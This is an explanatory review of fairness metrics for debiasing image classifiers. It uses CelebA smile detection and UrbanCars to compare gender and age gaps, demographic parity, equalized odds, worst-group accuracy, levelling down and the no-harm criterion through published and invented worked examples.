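In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) trained small neural networks on census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Without a fairness constraint, the share of high earners the network identified was 8.7 points higher among men than among women. With a constraint on the difference in positive predictions, it was 8.7 points higher among women. Absolute gaps would have shown no change, but their signed gaps showed the reversal.

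### Accuracy parity, demographic parity and equalized odds

Fairness research outside this benchmark mostly compares women and men directly. Three common criteria are accuracy parity, demographic parity and equalized odds. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) defines all three and a gap for each.

Two rates are needed for the definitions. The true positive rate is the share of smiling people whom the classifier labels as smiling. The false positive rate is the share of non-smiling people whom it labels as smiling. For women and men, the gaps are:

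- Accuracy parity gap: the absolute difference in accuracy between women and men.
- Demographic parity gap: the absolute difference between the share of women and the share of men whom the classifier labels as smiling, whether or not the label is correct.
- Equalized odds gap: the absolute difference in true positive rates or in false positive rates, whichever is larger.

A classifier satisfies a criterion if the corresponding gap is zero. *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (2025) notes that accuracy parity concerns overall correctness, not particular kinds of error. A classifier can therefore satisfy it while missing the smiles of many men and predicting smiles for equally many women who aren't smiling.

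Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, does not depend on the correct answers, so it is practical where reliable labels are missing. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raise two objections to it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. It also rules out a perfect classifier when the true rates differ between groups. If 60% of the women and 40% of the men in a set of photographs are smiling, a classifier that is always right has a demographic parity gap of 20 percentage points.

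Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds as an alternative that a perfect classifier always satisfies. It compares smiling women only with smiling men, and non-smiling women only with non-smiling men. A weaker version, equal opportunity, compares only the true positive rates. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of fairness methods whose measures include demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. Its tasks include smile detection on CelebA, with gender and age as the sensitive attributes.

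Equalized odds considers each class separately, but a classifier that always answers "smiling" still satisfies it. This classifier has a true positive rate and a false positive rate of 100% for both women and men, so its equalized odds gap is zero. Hardt and colleagues note that any constant classifier satisfies the criterion trivially. All of these gaps should therefore be reported alongside accuracy.

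### How the gaps are related on a balanced test set

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) show in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that a classifier can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds only if the groups have equal base rates or the classifier is random. The base rate here is the share of people in a group who are actually smiling. It is 50% for both women and men in the test set of Hu and colleagues, so the two criteria do not conflict there.

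Equal base rates of 50% also make the gaps easy to relate. Let a be the women's true positive rate minus the men's, and b the women's false positive rate minus the men's. Then:

- Demographic parity gap = |a + b| / 2
- Accuracy parity gap = |a − b| / 2
- Equalized odds gap = the larger of |a| and |b|

The accuracy formula has a minus sign because false positives are errors. The larger of |a| and |b| equals |a + b| / 2 plus |a − b| / 2, so on this test set the equalized odds gap is the sum of the other two gaps. If the equalized odds gap is zero, so are the other two. Zhao and colleagues prove a bound for the general case, in which the accuracy gap can also grow with the difference in base rates.

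Rivas and Frank prove that when the base rate is 50% in both groups, a demographic parity gap of zero is compatible with any difference in true positive rates, up to 100 percentage points. The difference reaches 100 points when a classifier is right about every woman and wrong about every man. Such a classifier labels half of the women and half of the men as smiling, but the men it labels as smiling are the ones who are not.

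The gender gap of Hu and colleagues is closely related to demographic parity. Because classifying a non-smiling man correctly means not labelling him as smiling, comparing gender-aligned with gender-conflicting images amounts to comparing how often the classifier labels women and men as smiling. If both differences in the formula have the same sign, the gender gap equals the demographic parity gap on the balanced test set; otherwise it is larger. ERM's gender gap of 41.0 thus means that the network labelled women as smiling about 41 percentage points more often than men, although equal numbers of both were smiling.

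### A worked comparison

An invented classifier shows how far the measures can disagree. It has these accuracies, which are the same for young and old people:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 94% | 76% |
| Not smiling | 86% | 78% |

All four measures follow from these numbers:

- **Gender gap:** AA and AC each pool smiling women with non-smiling men, for an accuracy of (94 + 78) / 2 = 86%. CA and CC pool smiling men with non-smiling women, for (76 + 86) / 2 = 81%. The gender gap is 5 points.
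- **Accuracy parity gap:** Accuracy is (94 + 86) / 2 = 90% on women and (76 + 78) / 2 = 77% on men, a gap of 13 points.
- **Demographic parity gap:** The false positive rates are 14% for women and 22% for men. The classifier labels (94 + 14) / 2 = 54% of women and (76 + 22) / 2 = 49% of men as smiling, a gap of 5 points.
- **Equalized odds gap:** The true positive rates differ by 18 points and the false positive rates by 8, so the gap is 18 points.

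The classifier's gender gap is 5 points, smaller than that of any method in the 2023 results, including Echoes. Yet it misses 24% of men's smiles and only 6% of women's. This difference mostly cancels out in the gender gap because the classifier is also less accurate on non-smiling men than on non-smiling women.

The next table adds the extreme cases from above and one more invented classifier. Worst-group accuracy is in per cent and the gaps are in points:

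| Classifier | Worst group | Gender gap | Accuracy parity gap | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 76 | 5 | 13 | 5 | 18 |
| Always answers "smiling" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Women smile, men do not" | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Right about all women, wrong about all men | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 95% on young women and old men, 75% on old women and young men | 75 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

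Accuracy parity does not detect the pure gender shortcut in the third row, because a classifier that uses this shortcut misclassifies half of the women and half of the men. The gender gap and demographic parity do not detect the complete failure on men in the fourth row. Of the four gaps, only equalized odds is large in both cases.

In the last row, the gender gap is 20 points and the other three are zero. The classifier is 85% accurate on both women and men, but only because its high accuracy on young women offsets its low accuracy on old women, and the reverse is true for men. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) makes this objection to statistical parity, that parity for a group does not imply parity for its subsets. The gender gap isn't zero because its formula takes the absolute difference between cells separately for age-aligned and age-conflicting images, so the two differences can't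 cancel.

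## Combining the gender gap and the age gap

A debiasing method can narrow the gender gap and widen the age gap, or the reverse. Papers combine the gaps into an average gap to rank methods by a single number. For the smiling task, they use two formulas, which depend on different alignment cells.

### The average of two unsigned gaps

Hu and colleagues take the plain mean of their gender gap and age gap. This mean is 26.1 points for ERM, between 24.6 and 25.9 for the five other baselines, and 7.1 for Echoes.

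This mean has a property that is easy to miss. Let each cell's name stand for its accuracy, and suppose that accuracy never rises when an image breaks one more pattern. The absolute values then make no difference, and the two middle cells cancel:

average gap = [(AA − CA) + (AC − CC) + (AA − AC) + (CA − CC)] / 4 = (AA − CC) / 2

The average gap is therefore half the difference in accuracy between the best cell and the worst. Accuracy on images that break only one pattern does not affect it. For example, a classifier with 98% accuracy on AA, 94% on AC, 65% on CA and 46% on CC has an average gap of 26 points. A classifier with 98%, 50%, 48% and 46% on the same cells has the same average gap, although it misclassifies about half of the images that break only one pattern.

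If some differences have the opposite sign, the average gap can only be larger than half the difference in accuracy between AA and CC. Echoes has an average gap of 7.1 points, so its accuracies on AA and CC differ by at most about 14 points.

### Three drops from in-distribution accuracy

The other formula comes from *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the UrbanCars dataset to study classifiers with two shortcuts. Each image shows a car pasted onto a background, with another object beside it. The target is the type of car, either urban (such as a sedan) or country (such as a pickup truck). The bias attributes are the background (such as an alley or a forest road) and the object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow).

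Li and colleagues' training set has 4,000 images per class and a skew ratio of 95% for both attributes. The two skews are independent within each class, so the four combinations of the attributes make up 90.25%, 4.75%, 4.75% and 0.25% of its images. The test set is balanced. Hu and colleagues gave their CelebA sets the same size and skew.

Li and colleagues start from in-distribution accuracy (ID), here weighted by these cell shares, and measure how far accuracy falls below it in each of the other cells. Translated to gender and age, the three gaps are:

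- Gender gap = CA − ID
- Age gap = AC − ID
- Combined gap = CC − ID

A negative number means the classifier does worse on the conflicting images than on data like the training data, and a positive number means it does better. The gender gap covers only images whose age follows the training pattern, and the age gap covers only images whose gender follows it. Hu and colleagues' gaps also include the comparisons in which the other attribute is misleading.

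Kappiyath and colleagues compute these gaps on CelebA and average all three. Each gap subtracts ID, so the average equals the mean accuracy of the three conflicting cells minus ID. Each conflicting cell counts equally, unlike in the average of Hu and colleagues. The two invented classifiers above, which tie at 26 points, have three-gap averages of −27.8 and −45.2.

The appendix to the Sebra paper defines a gap as ID minus the accuracy on "uncommon" groups, which would make a drop positive, but its tables print drops as negative numbers. The appendix also leaves unclear whether the gender gap covers CA alone, as in UrbanCars, or CA and CC together. The gap must cover CA alone, given the published results. Sebra has an ID of 88.61%, a gender gap of −2.21 and a combined gap of −20.36, so if the gender gap pooled CA and CC, accuracy on CA would have to be about 104.5% to offset the low accuracy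 on CC.

### One model measured both ways

The cell accuracies of the ERM network of Hu and colleagues, reconstructed earlier from their averages, are 98.3% for AA, 94.7% for AC, 64.8% for CA and 46.2% for CC. With the UrbanCars shares as weights, its in-distribution accuracy is:

0.9025 × 98.3 + 0.0475 × 94.7 + 0.0475 × 64.8 + 0.0025 × 46.2 = 96.4%

Both sets of gaps follow:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
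|---|---|---|
| Unsigned gender gap | (33.5 + 48.5) / 2 | 41.0 |
| Unsigned age gap | (3.6 + 18.6) / 2 | 11.1 |
| Average of the two | (41.0 + 11.1) / 2 | 26.1 |
| Signed gender gap | 64.8 − 96.4 | −31.6 |
| Signed age gap | 94.7 − 96.4 | −1.7 |
| Signed combined gap | 46.2 − 96.4 | −50.2 |
| Average of the three | (−31.6 − 1.7 − 50.2) / 3 | −27.8 |

The two averages are similar in size by coincidence, but the individual gaps differ between the two formulas. For the same network and images, the age gap is 11.1 points by one and 1.7 points by the other.

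One of the calculation's three assumptions is that accuracy falls with each pattern an image breaks. Without it, the published averages also fit a network with 46.2% accuracy on CA and 64.8% on CC, which swaps the values of the signed gender gap and the combined gap. Hu and colleagues rule this out by reporting that errors peak when both attributes conflict.

We also assume that the two skews are independent, because Hu and colleagues give only the 95% figure for each attribute. This assumption matters little here, because ID lies between 95.7% and 96.4% however much the skews overlap.

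Comparing the result with the Sebra paper requires the third assumption, that both papers describe the same ERM network, but they evidently measured different ones. Kappiyath and colleagues report signed gaps for ERM of −22.7, −2.03 and −43.77, against the −31.6, −1.7 and −50.2 calculated here. The age gaps agree, but the gender gaps differ by more than rounding can explain. Their ID of 96.43% does suggest the same network, but it is weak evidence because AA makes up 90% of that figure, so a nine-point change in CA would move it by only 0.4 points.

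### The interaction between gender and age

An age conflict lowers the ERM network's accuracy by 15 points more when gender is misleading too, as the two terms of the unsigned age gap show. Statisticians call such a difference an interaction. If the losses from an age conflict and a gender conflict added up, accuracy on CC would be 98.3 − 3.6 − 33.5 = 61.2%, not 46.2%. The three signed gaps also show the interaction, because the combined gap of −50.2 is much larger in magnitude than the other two together.

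An age conflict lowers accuracy more when gender also conflicts, but this is weak evidence that the network relies more on age when gender is misleading, because the size of an interaction depends on the scale. Accuracy has a ceiling, and a network that is 98% accurate has few borderline images that an age conflict could turn into errors. The pattern reverses when performance is measured in odds, meaning correct answers per error. An age conflict cuts the odds from about 58 to 18 when gender is aligned, a factor of 3.2, and from 1.8 to 0.9 when gender conflicts, a factor of 2.1. The extra failures on CC still affect the people in those images, but explaining them does not require a special mechanism.

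### Sebra's gaps on CelebA

Sebra's signed gaps are −2.21 for gender, −6.89 for age and −20.36 for both, with an average of −9.82. The average for ERM in the same paper is −22.83. Adding each gap to ID gives Sebra's cell accuracies: 86.4% on CA, 81.7% on AC and 68.3% on CC. AA must then be about 89.1% for the weighted mean to come out at 88.61%. These four numbers are enough to calculate the gaps of Hu and colleagues as well:

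| Network | Signed gender | Signed age | Signed combined | Average of three | Unsigned gender | Unsigned age | Average of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | −22.7 | −2.0 | −43.8 | −22.8 | 32.9 | 12.3 | 22.6 |
| Sebra | −2.2 | −6.9 | −20.4 | −9.8 | 8.1 | 12.8 | 10.4 |

Sebra's signed age gap is more than three times ERM's, but their unsigned age gaps are almost the same. This is because the signed age gap covers only images whose gender follows the training pattern. ERM classifies most of these images correctly with the help of gender, whatever it has learned about age. Sebra relies much less on gender, so a misleading age affects its predictions on these images more. A larger signed age gap can therefore reveal an existing reliance on age that had been hidden by reliance on gender.

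Neither measure shows any progress on age. Sebra's improvement in both averages comes from the gender gap, which a reader would miss by looking only at an average gap that falls by more than half.

The conversion also allows a rough comparison with Echoes, whose two gaps average 7.1 points. Sebra's average is larger, at 10.4 points, although its worst-group accuracy is higher (65.3% against 58.7%). The published figures of −9.82 and 7.1 are different quantities, so comparing them directly gives the right order only by chance.

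### When one shortcut replaces another

Li and colleagues named their paper after the fairground game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. Their main finding is that methods which reduce reliance on one shortcut often increase reliance on the other. They trained a ResNet-50 on UrbanCars with each method, averaged six runs, and gave some methods labels for only one of the two bias attributes. DI (Domain Independent) in the table is, like Group DRO, a supervised method. The last column is the mean of the three gaps:

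| Method | Labels used in training | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 | −31.9 |
| Group DRO | background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 | −29.2 |
| Group DRO | object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 | −28.9 |
| DI | background | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 | −16.7 |
| Group DRO | both | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 | −10.3 |

With background labels alone, Group DRO shrinks the background gap to about a quarter of its size but more than doubles the object gap. With object labels alone, it shrinks the object gap and widens the background gap. In both cases the average of the two gaps falls slightly, so a paper that reported only that average would present either network as a small improvement.

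Part of this effect arises because, as just described for age, a misleading object has more influence on images with the usual background once a network stops using the background. Converting the table to the formula of Hu and colleagues, which also covers images with an unusual background, gives a smaller effect. The object gap grows from 33.3 to 40.5 points when Group DRO has background labels, and the background gap grows from 37.4 to 43.8 points when it has object labels. The trade-off remains, but the gap for the unlabeled attribute grows by about a fifth instead of doubling.

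Methods without labels have the same problem. Li and colleagues trained JTT's first model, whose errors decide which images get extra weight, for one or two epochs. With one epoch, the final network had a background gap of −8.1 and an object gap of −13.3. With two, the gaps were −23.3 and −5.3. Networks seem to learn the two shortcuts at different times. After one epoch, ERM's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%, while after two epochs both figures were about 71%. The first model's stopping time therefore determines which shortcut its errors mainly reveal.

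Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, avoided a trade-off. It trains separate final layers, each on images altered to break one shortcut, then combines their predictions. Its three gaps were −2.1, −2.7 and −5.9, with an ID of 96.7%. The method needs no labels for individual images, but users must know in advance which shortcuts to break.

### Equal weights, other weights or the largest gap

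The three-gap average gives a third of the weight to CC, which makes up 0.25% of the training data. Weighting the gaps by the training shares of their cells would reduce CC's weight to 2.6%. For the ERM network of Hu and colleagues, the average would change from −27.8 to −17.5. This weighting suits a user who expects data like the training data, but, like average accuracy, it gives the rarest images very little weight.

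Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, argue against equal weights. They examine a measure of bias amplification, which compares how often each combination of bias attributes occurs with each label in the training data and in a model's predictions. Because the measure counts all combinations equally, a few rare ones with unreliable estimates can dominate the result. Dwivedi and colleagues propose leaving out combinations that have fewer than a minimum number of training images, or weighting each combination by its frequency.

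Their results show that the choice of weighting can change how methods rank. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, an earlier debiasing method called BAdd scored 9.46 with equal weights, worse than ERM's 8.55. Without the rare combinations, it scored 3.53, far better than ERM's 8.53. On CelebA, where the target was gender and the bias attributes were lipstick and heavy make-up, the methods ranked in the same order under all three weightings.

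A balanced test set partly addresses the objection, because CC has as many test images as any other cell. Dwivedi and colleagues' final proposal divides each combination's score by the square root of its test count, which gives rarer combinations more weight. On a balanced test set, the weights are equal. Deciding whose errors matter still requires a judgement that no formula can replace.

Another option is to report the largest drop instead of the mean. The largest drop is 50.2 points for the ERM network of Hu and colleagues and 20.4 points for Sebra. Worst-group accuracy extends this idea by taking the minimum over single groups instead of cells. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) uses this metric for both CelebA and UrbanCars, taking the minimum over every combination of the target and all bias attributes.

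Li and colleagues introduced their gaps because they considered worst-group accuracy too narrow, covering only groups in which both attributes conflict. In their own results, DI with background labels is an exception, because it does slightly worse when only the object is unusual (−27.0) than when both attributes are (−25.2). Their objection still holds in a different form, because the largest drop can shrink while another gap grows. Group DRO with background labels reduces the largest drop from 69.2 points to 56.5 but more than doubles the object gap. That increase is visible only in the separate gaps, not in the mean or the maximum.

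### Failures at an intersection

Parity for a whole group does not guarantee parity for its subsets, such as old women. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, call this problem fairness gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral districts to favour a party. In their example, race and gender are independent and evenly split, and a classifier gives a positive answer to black men and white women only. Half of each gender and half of each race receive a positive answer, so there is perfect parity on each attribute alone, even though black women and white men never receive a positive answer.

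The combined gap does not solve this, even though it covers both gender and age, because it groups images by alignment rather than by the person's gender and age. CC contains both smiling old men and non-smiling young women, who share neither gender nor age.

A mild version of Kearns and colleagues' example shows the consequence. Suppose a classifier leans towards "smiling" for young women and old men, and towards "not smiling" for old women and young men. Its accuracy is 95% where this tendency happens to be right and 75% where it is wrong:

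| | Young women | Old women | Young men | Old men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 95% | 75% | 75% | 95% |
| Not smiling | 75% | 95% | 95% | 75% |
| Share labelled as smiling | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% |

Each alignment cell combines one group with 95% accuracy and one with 75%, so all four cells have 85% accuracy. The gender gap, the age gap, the combined gap and both averages are zero. The classifier is equally accurate for women and men and labels the same share of each as smiling, and the same is true of young and old people. But it labels young women as smiling 20 percentage points more often than old women, although half of each are smiling. This difference is visible only in the accuracies of the eight groups or in a comparison of the four combinations of gender and age.

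Kearns and colleagues found similar failures when they applied standard learning methods to real datasets. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), later experiments showed that common fairness methods, including reweighting and adversarial debiasing, often meet their targets for single attributes but miss them for combinations of attributes.

Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect classifier would fail a fairness check over every conceivable subgroup, because the people it misclassifies form one such subgroup. They therefore check only subgroups defined by simple rules over protected attributes, and prove that finding a violation can still be computationally hard when there are many attributes. Gender and age alone give only four combinations, so a paper can list them all.

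### Converting one paper's gap into another's

Going from the three signed gaps to the two unsigned ones requires ID, each of the three gaps and the training shares of the cells. The steps are:

1. Add each gap to ID to get the accuracies on CA, AC and CC.
2. Solve the weighted mean for AA. With two independent skews of 95%, AA = ID − [0.0475 × (gender gap + age gap) + 0.0025 × combined gap] / 0.9025, with drops entered as negative numbers.
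3. Insert the four accuracies into the formulas of Hu and colleagues.

The result is exact for a single network. It can be too small for an average over several runs if a difference changes sign between runs, because Hu and colleagues' formula takes absolute values.

Calculating the four cell accuracies from the two unsigned gaps and the average group accuracy also requires the accuracy of one cell and the direction of each difference, because the three values give only three equations for four unknowns. Hu and colleagues provide both for ERM but not for Echoes, their own approach. The 98.4% on AA that they publish for Echoes comes from the deliberately biased helper model, not the debiased one, so the signed gaps of Echoes cannot be calculated.

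An average gap alone cannot be converted in either direction. Neither can the two numbers *BiasEdit* reports for its method on the smiling task, an ID of 96.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 63.4%. That ID implies an accuracy of at least 96% on AA but barely constrains the accuracy on the conflicting cells.

Even a correct conversion does not make two experiments comparable. For ERM on UrbanCars, Li and colleagues' figures convert to an unsigned background gap of 37.4 points and an object gap of 33.3. Hu and colleagues trained their own ERM network, a ResNet-18 instead of a ResNet-50, and report gaps of 48.9 and 23.7. The formula, the dataset and the name of the method are the same, so the difference of about ten points in each gap comes from the networks and how they were trained and tested. This difference is larger than those between many of the debiasing methods in these tables.

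## Small gaps reached by lowering accuracy

The accuracy gap between two groups shrinks when the lower accuracy rises or the higher one falls. If a classifier is right on 95% of one group and 75% of another, closing the gap can leave both at 95% or both at 75%. Philosophers and lawyers call the second outcome levelling down. Both outcomes have a gap of zero, so they look the same in a table that lists only gaps.

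### How levelling down happens

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer to explain the problem. Its recall, the share of future cancers it flags, is lower for Black patients than for white patients. The developers first relabel the least certain "low risk" Black patients as "high risk", which catches more cancers but leads to more needless scans. At some point, further relabelling would lower accuracy too much, though a gap in recall remains. The developers can still close it by relabelling some white patients as "low risk", but the system then misses more cancers in white patients without helping any Black patients.

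Developers can unintentionally close a gap partly by making a classifier worse for one group. Requiring equal recall doesn't set how high recall should be, so developers usually look for the most accurate classifier that meets the requirement. Changing the predictions the classifier is least sure of reduces accuracy the least, and both groups contain such cases. Raising one group's recall and lowering the other's is therefore often the way to close the gap with the least loss of accuracy. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits.

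In computer vision, every group can lose. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, compared debiasing methods on CelebA with women and men as the groups, and averaged the results over 13 target attributes, including smiling. The table gives rates in per cent. The last column is the equal opportunity gap, the difference between the two true positive rates, in points:

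| Network | Accuracy, better group | Accuracy, worse group | True positive rate, better group | True positive rate, worse group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.5 | 90.1 | 73.9 | 61.3 | 12.5 |
| With a fairness penalty | 94.4 | 87.9 | 56.1 | 52.3 | 3.8 |
| Adaptive g-SMOTE | 94.4 | 90.4 | 74.1 | 59.8 | 14.3 |

The fairness penalty raises the training loss when the network's average scores differ between women and men who have the target attribute. It cut the gap by more than two thirds, but the network then recognised the attribute less often in both groups. Accuracy in the worse group fell by 2.3 points, and the difference in accuracy between the groups grew from 4.3 to 6.6 points.

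Adaptive g-SMOTE, Zietlow and colleagues' own method, adds synthetic faces to the training data for whichever group performs worst. It raised accuracy in the worse group but widened the equal opportunity gap, so a ranking by that gap would put it last. However, the accuracy gain was only 0.2 points, and the lower of the two groups' true positive rates fell.

Zietlow and colleagues attribute the problem to memorisation, which also kept Group DRO from helping in the experiments described earlier. Once a network fits every training image, a fairness constraint computed on those images has no errors left to correct. The gap on test images can still shrink if the method makes the network less accurate, for instance by adding noise to its training, because random and constant classifiers have no gap.

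The gap can also shrink while the worst group's accuracy improves. When Zietlow and colleagues defined four groups by gender and target and used the full training set, their method raised worst-group accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1% and cut the equal opportunity gap from 22.0 to 12.3 points, though average accuracy fell by 1.6 points. They recommend judging a classifier by the error rate of its worst group, which falls only if that group is classified more accurately.

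### Can equality justify the loss?

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept gaps as a warning that a system treats groups differently. They object to using gaps to choose models, because a gap alone does not show which groups gained and which lost.

One reply is that equality matters in itself. A strict egalitarian would say that abolishing public housing is good in at least one respect if it ends an unequal distribution of housing, however badly the tenants fare. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite a paper on fairness metrics by Kuppler and colleagues, who see no obvious reason why some people should deserve or need a higher risk of prediction errors than others. On that view, unequal error rates are wrong and should be corrected even if nobody's error rate improves.

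The standard objection is that an outcome can hardly be better if it is better for nobody. Most egalitarians avoid this objection by valuing welfare as well as equality. They can then say that levelling down increases equality but reduces welfare, and that the loss may outweigh the gain.

Another defence is that lowering accuracy can have indirect benefits. Benton County, Oregon, suspended all marriage licences during a legal dispute over same-sex marriage, and gay and lesbian residents understood this as support for their cause. A developer could similarly limit a classifier's accuracy for the largest group of customers until the company made it work for everyone else. But equal treatment can also express contempt, as when Jackson, Mississippi, closed all its public swimming pools after a court ordered the city to desegregate them.

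Levelling down is easiest to defend when people compete for something scarce, such as a college's sports budget, because one group's advantage comes at another's expense. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that accuracy is usually different, since missing one patient's cancer does not help find another's. Their argument is convincing for medical screening and for a camera that takes a photo when it detects a smile. It would be less convincing if an employer used a smile detector to rank job applicants, because an error in one applicant's favour could deny another the job.

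Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints as an alternative to equal rates. These require every group to reach a set level of recall or some other rate, so lowering the better-served group's rate does not help meet them. However, for a given degree of equality, the resulting classifier is typically less accurate overall than one that levels down.

### Narrow eyes, arched eyebrows and a coin flip

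The other two targets in the Echoes experiments of Hu and colleagues, narrow eyes and arched eyebrows, are a difficult case for gap measures. The table compares ERM and Echoes with the baseline that had the next-highest worst-group accuracy, and with a coin flip:

| Target | Classifier | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gender gap | Age gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow eyes | ERM | 60.6 | 13.1 | 62.7 | 19.4 |
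| Narrow eyes | DebiAN | 62.4 | 16.3 | 56.1 | 19.5 |
| Narrow eyes | Echoes | 62.1 | 48.3 | 7.9 | 15.7 |
| Arched eyebrows | ERM | 61.9 | 9.6 | 63.5 | 19.9 |
| Arched eyebrows | LfF | 60.8 | 14.9 | 56.9 | 22.5 |
| Arched eyebrows | Echoes | 58.0 | 35.5 | 7.5 | 21.7 |
| Either | Coin flip, true values | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

On both tasks, the coin flip has higher worst-group accuracy and smaller gaps than Echoes, although the results of 1,000 real flips would differ from these exact values by chance. Echoes does better only on average group accuracy.

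The average is informative here because half of the people in each combination of gender and age in the test set have the target attribute. Any classifier that relies only on gender and age therefore has a true average group accuracy of 50%, just like the coin. Any accuracy above 50% must come from something else in the picture. Echoes is 12.1 points above this level on narrow eyes and 8.0 points above it on arched eyebrows, compared with 10.6 and 11.9 for ERM. Scores are modest for every method, and doubtful labels for eyes and eyebrows may be part of the reason.

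Echoes also greatly improves worst-group accuracy over ERM, whose worst groups score 13.1% and 9.6%. ERM misclassifies about nine in ten people in these groups, which is worse than random guessing. Echoes removes most of that disadvantage, but on arched eyebrows it still misclassifies almost two in three people in the worst group.

The published averages also show where the accuracy came from. If both differences in the gender gap have the same sign, accuracy on gender-aligned images is the average group accuracy plus half the gap, and accuracy on gender-conflicting images is the average minus half the gap. This gives the following percentages, assuming that Echoes still does better on aligned images:

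| Target | Aligned, ERM | Aligned, Echoes | Conflicting, ERM | Conflicting, Echoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 96.5 | 73.2 | 55.5 | 65.9 |
| Narrow eyes | 92.0 | 66.1 | 29.3 | 58.2 |
| Arched eyebrows | 93.7 | 61.8 | 30.2 | 54.3 |

Echoes narrows the gap by lowering accuracy on aligned images and raising it on conflicting ones. On smiling, accuracy falls about 23 points on aligned images and rises about 10 on conflicting ones, so the drop accounts for more than two thirds of the narrowing. On narrow eyes, the gain of 29 points slightly exceeds the loss of 26. If Echoes overcorrected and is now more accurate on conflicting images than on aligned ones, both the losses and the gains are larger than they appear in the table.

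Some loss of accuracy on aligned images is expected, because a network that stops using gender as a shortcut loses the correct answers it got that way. Mittelstadt and colleagues do not object to losses that are necessary for another group to gain. The results for Echoes do not show how much of its loss was necessary.

### The no-harm criterion

A stricter standard forbids any loss. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, built a benchmark around the no-harm criterion, which compares a classifier h with an ERM classifier separately for each group a:

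E[R(h(X), Y) | A = a] ≤ E[R(h_ERM(X), Y) | A = a] for every a

Here X is an image, Y its correct label, A the person's group, and R a penalty for wrong predictions. If R is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the criterion is that no group has lower accuracy than under ERM. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) imposes the same condition on a model with a separate classifier for each group.

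An older proposal, *Fairness With Minimal Harm* (2019), looks for the smallest disparity among classifiers that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no group could do better without another doing worse. Such a classifier can still leave a group worse off than ERM does.

An invented example shows how the no-harm criterion differs from the other measures. The gender gap here is accuracy on gender-aligned images minus accuracy on gender-conflicting ones:

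| | ERM | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling women | 96 | 84 | 97 | 58 |
| Smiling men | 60 | 76 | 66 | 55 |
| Non-smiling women | 62 | 76 | 68 | 56 |
| Non-smiling men | 94 | 82 | 94 | 57 |
| Average group accuracy | 78.0 | 79.5 | 81.3 | 56.5 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 60 | 76 | 66 | 55 |
| Gender gap | 34 | 7 | 28.5 | 2 |

Method C has the smallest gap but is less accurate than ERM for every group. Method A has the highest worst-group accuracy, but its accuracy drops 12 points for both smiling women and non-smiling men. Only Method B passes the no-harm test on all four groups, although its gender gap remains large.

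A instead passes the criterion if the groups are simply women and men, as Tan and colleagues define them when gender is the sensitive attribute. With equal numbers of smiling and non-smiling faces, A raises accuracy from 79% to 80% for women and from 77% to 79% for men. Accuracy rises for women overall because the gains for non-smiling women outweigh the losses for smiling women. Like worst-group accuracy, the criterion depends on how the groups are defined.

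With two groups, Tan and colleagues also call a failure "sub-optimal" if the worse-served group gains while the other loses, and "degradation" if both lose. Echoes fails the criterion on smiling and arched eyebrows however the test images are grouped, because its overall average is below ERM's, which means at least one group must have lost accuracy. On narrow eyes, its average is higher than ERM's, so it could pass with women and men as the groups, but it fails when the groups are gender-aligned and gender-conflicting images.

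Failing this test is not always a reason to reject a method, because the test requires keeping all of ERM's accuracy, including the part that comes from the shortcut. That requirement makes more sense where each error does serious harm, as in medicine, than as a general test of whether a network has stopped using gender.

### Moving the decision threshold

Changing the decision threshold can also change accuracies and gaps, even though the network stays the same. A classifier usually computes a score and predicts "yes" if the score is above this threshold, often 0.5.

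Paul, Hadzic and colleagues (2020), in *TARA*, demonstrated this on CelebA. Their networks had to tell young faces from old ones, with gender as the bias attribute. They left older women out of the training data entirely and tested on equal numbers of young and old women and men. Their own method, TARA, adds generated images of the missing group and discourages the network from encoding gender. As a comparison, they kept the ordinary network and gave it separate thresholds for women and men, chosen on an extra balanced validation set so that true and false positive rates would match. The accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy between women and men:

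| Network | Accuracy | Accuracy gap | Lower accuracy of the two | AUC | AUC gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.1% | 21.7 | 58.3% | 0.751 | 0.124 |
| Ordinary, new thresholds | 70.0% | 0.7 | 69.3% | 0.751 | 0.124 |
| TARA, best variant | 73.7% | 11.8 | 67.8% | 0.816 | 0.101 |

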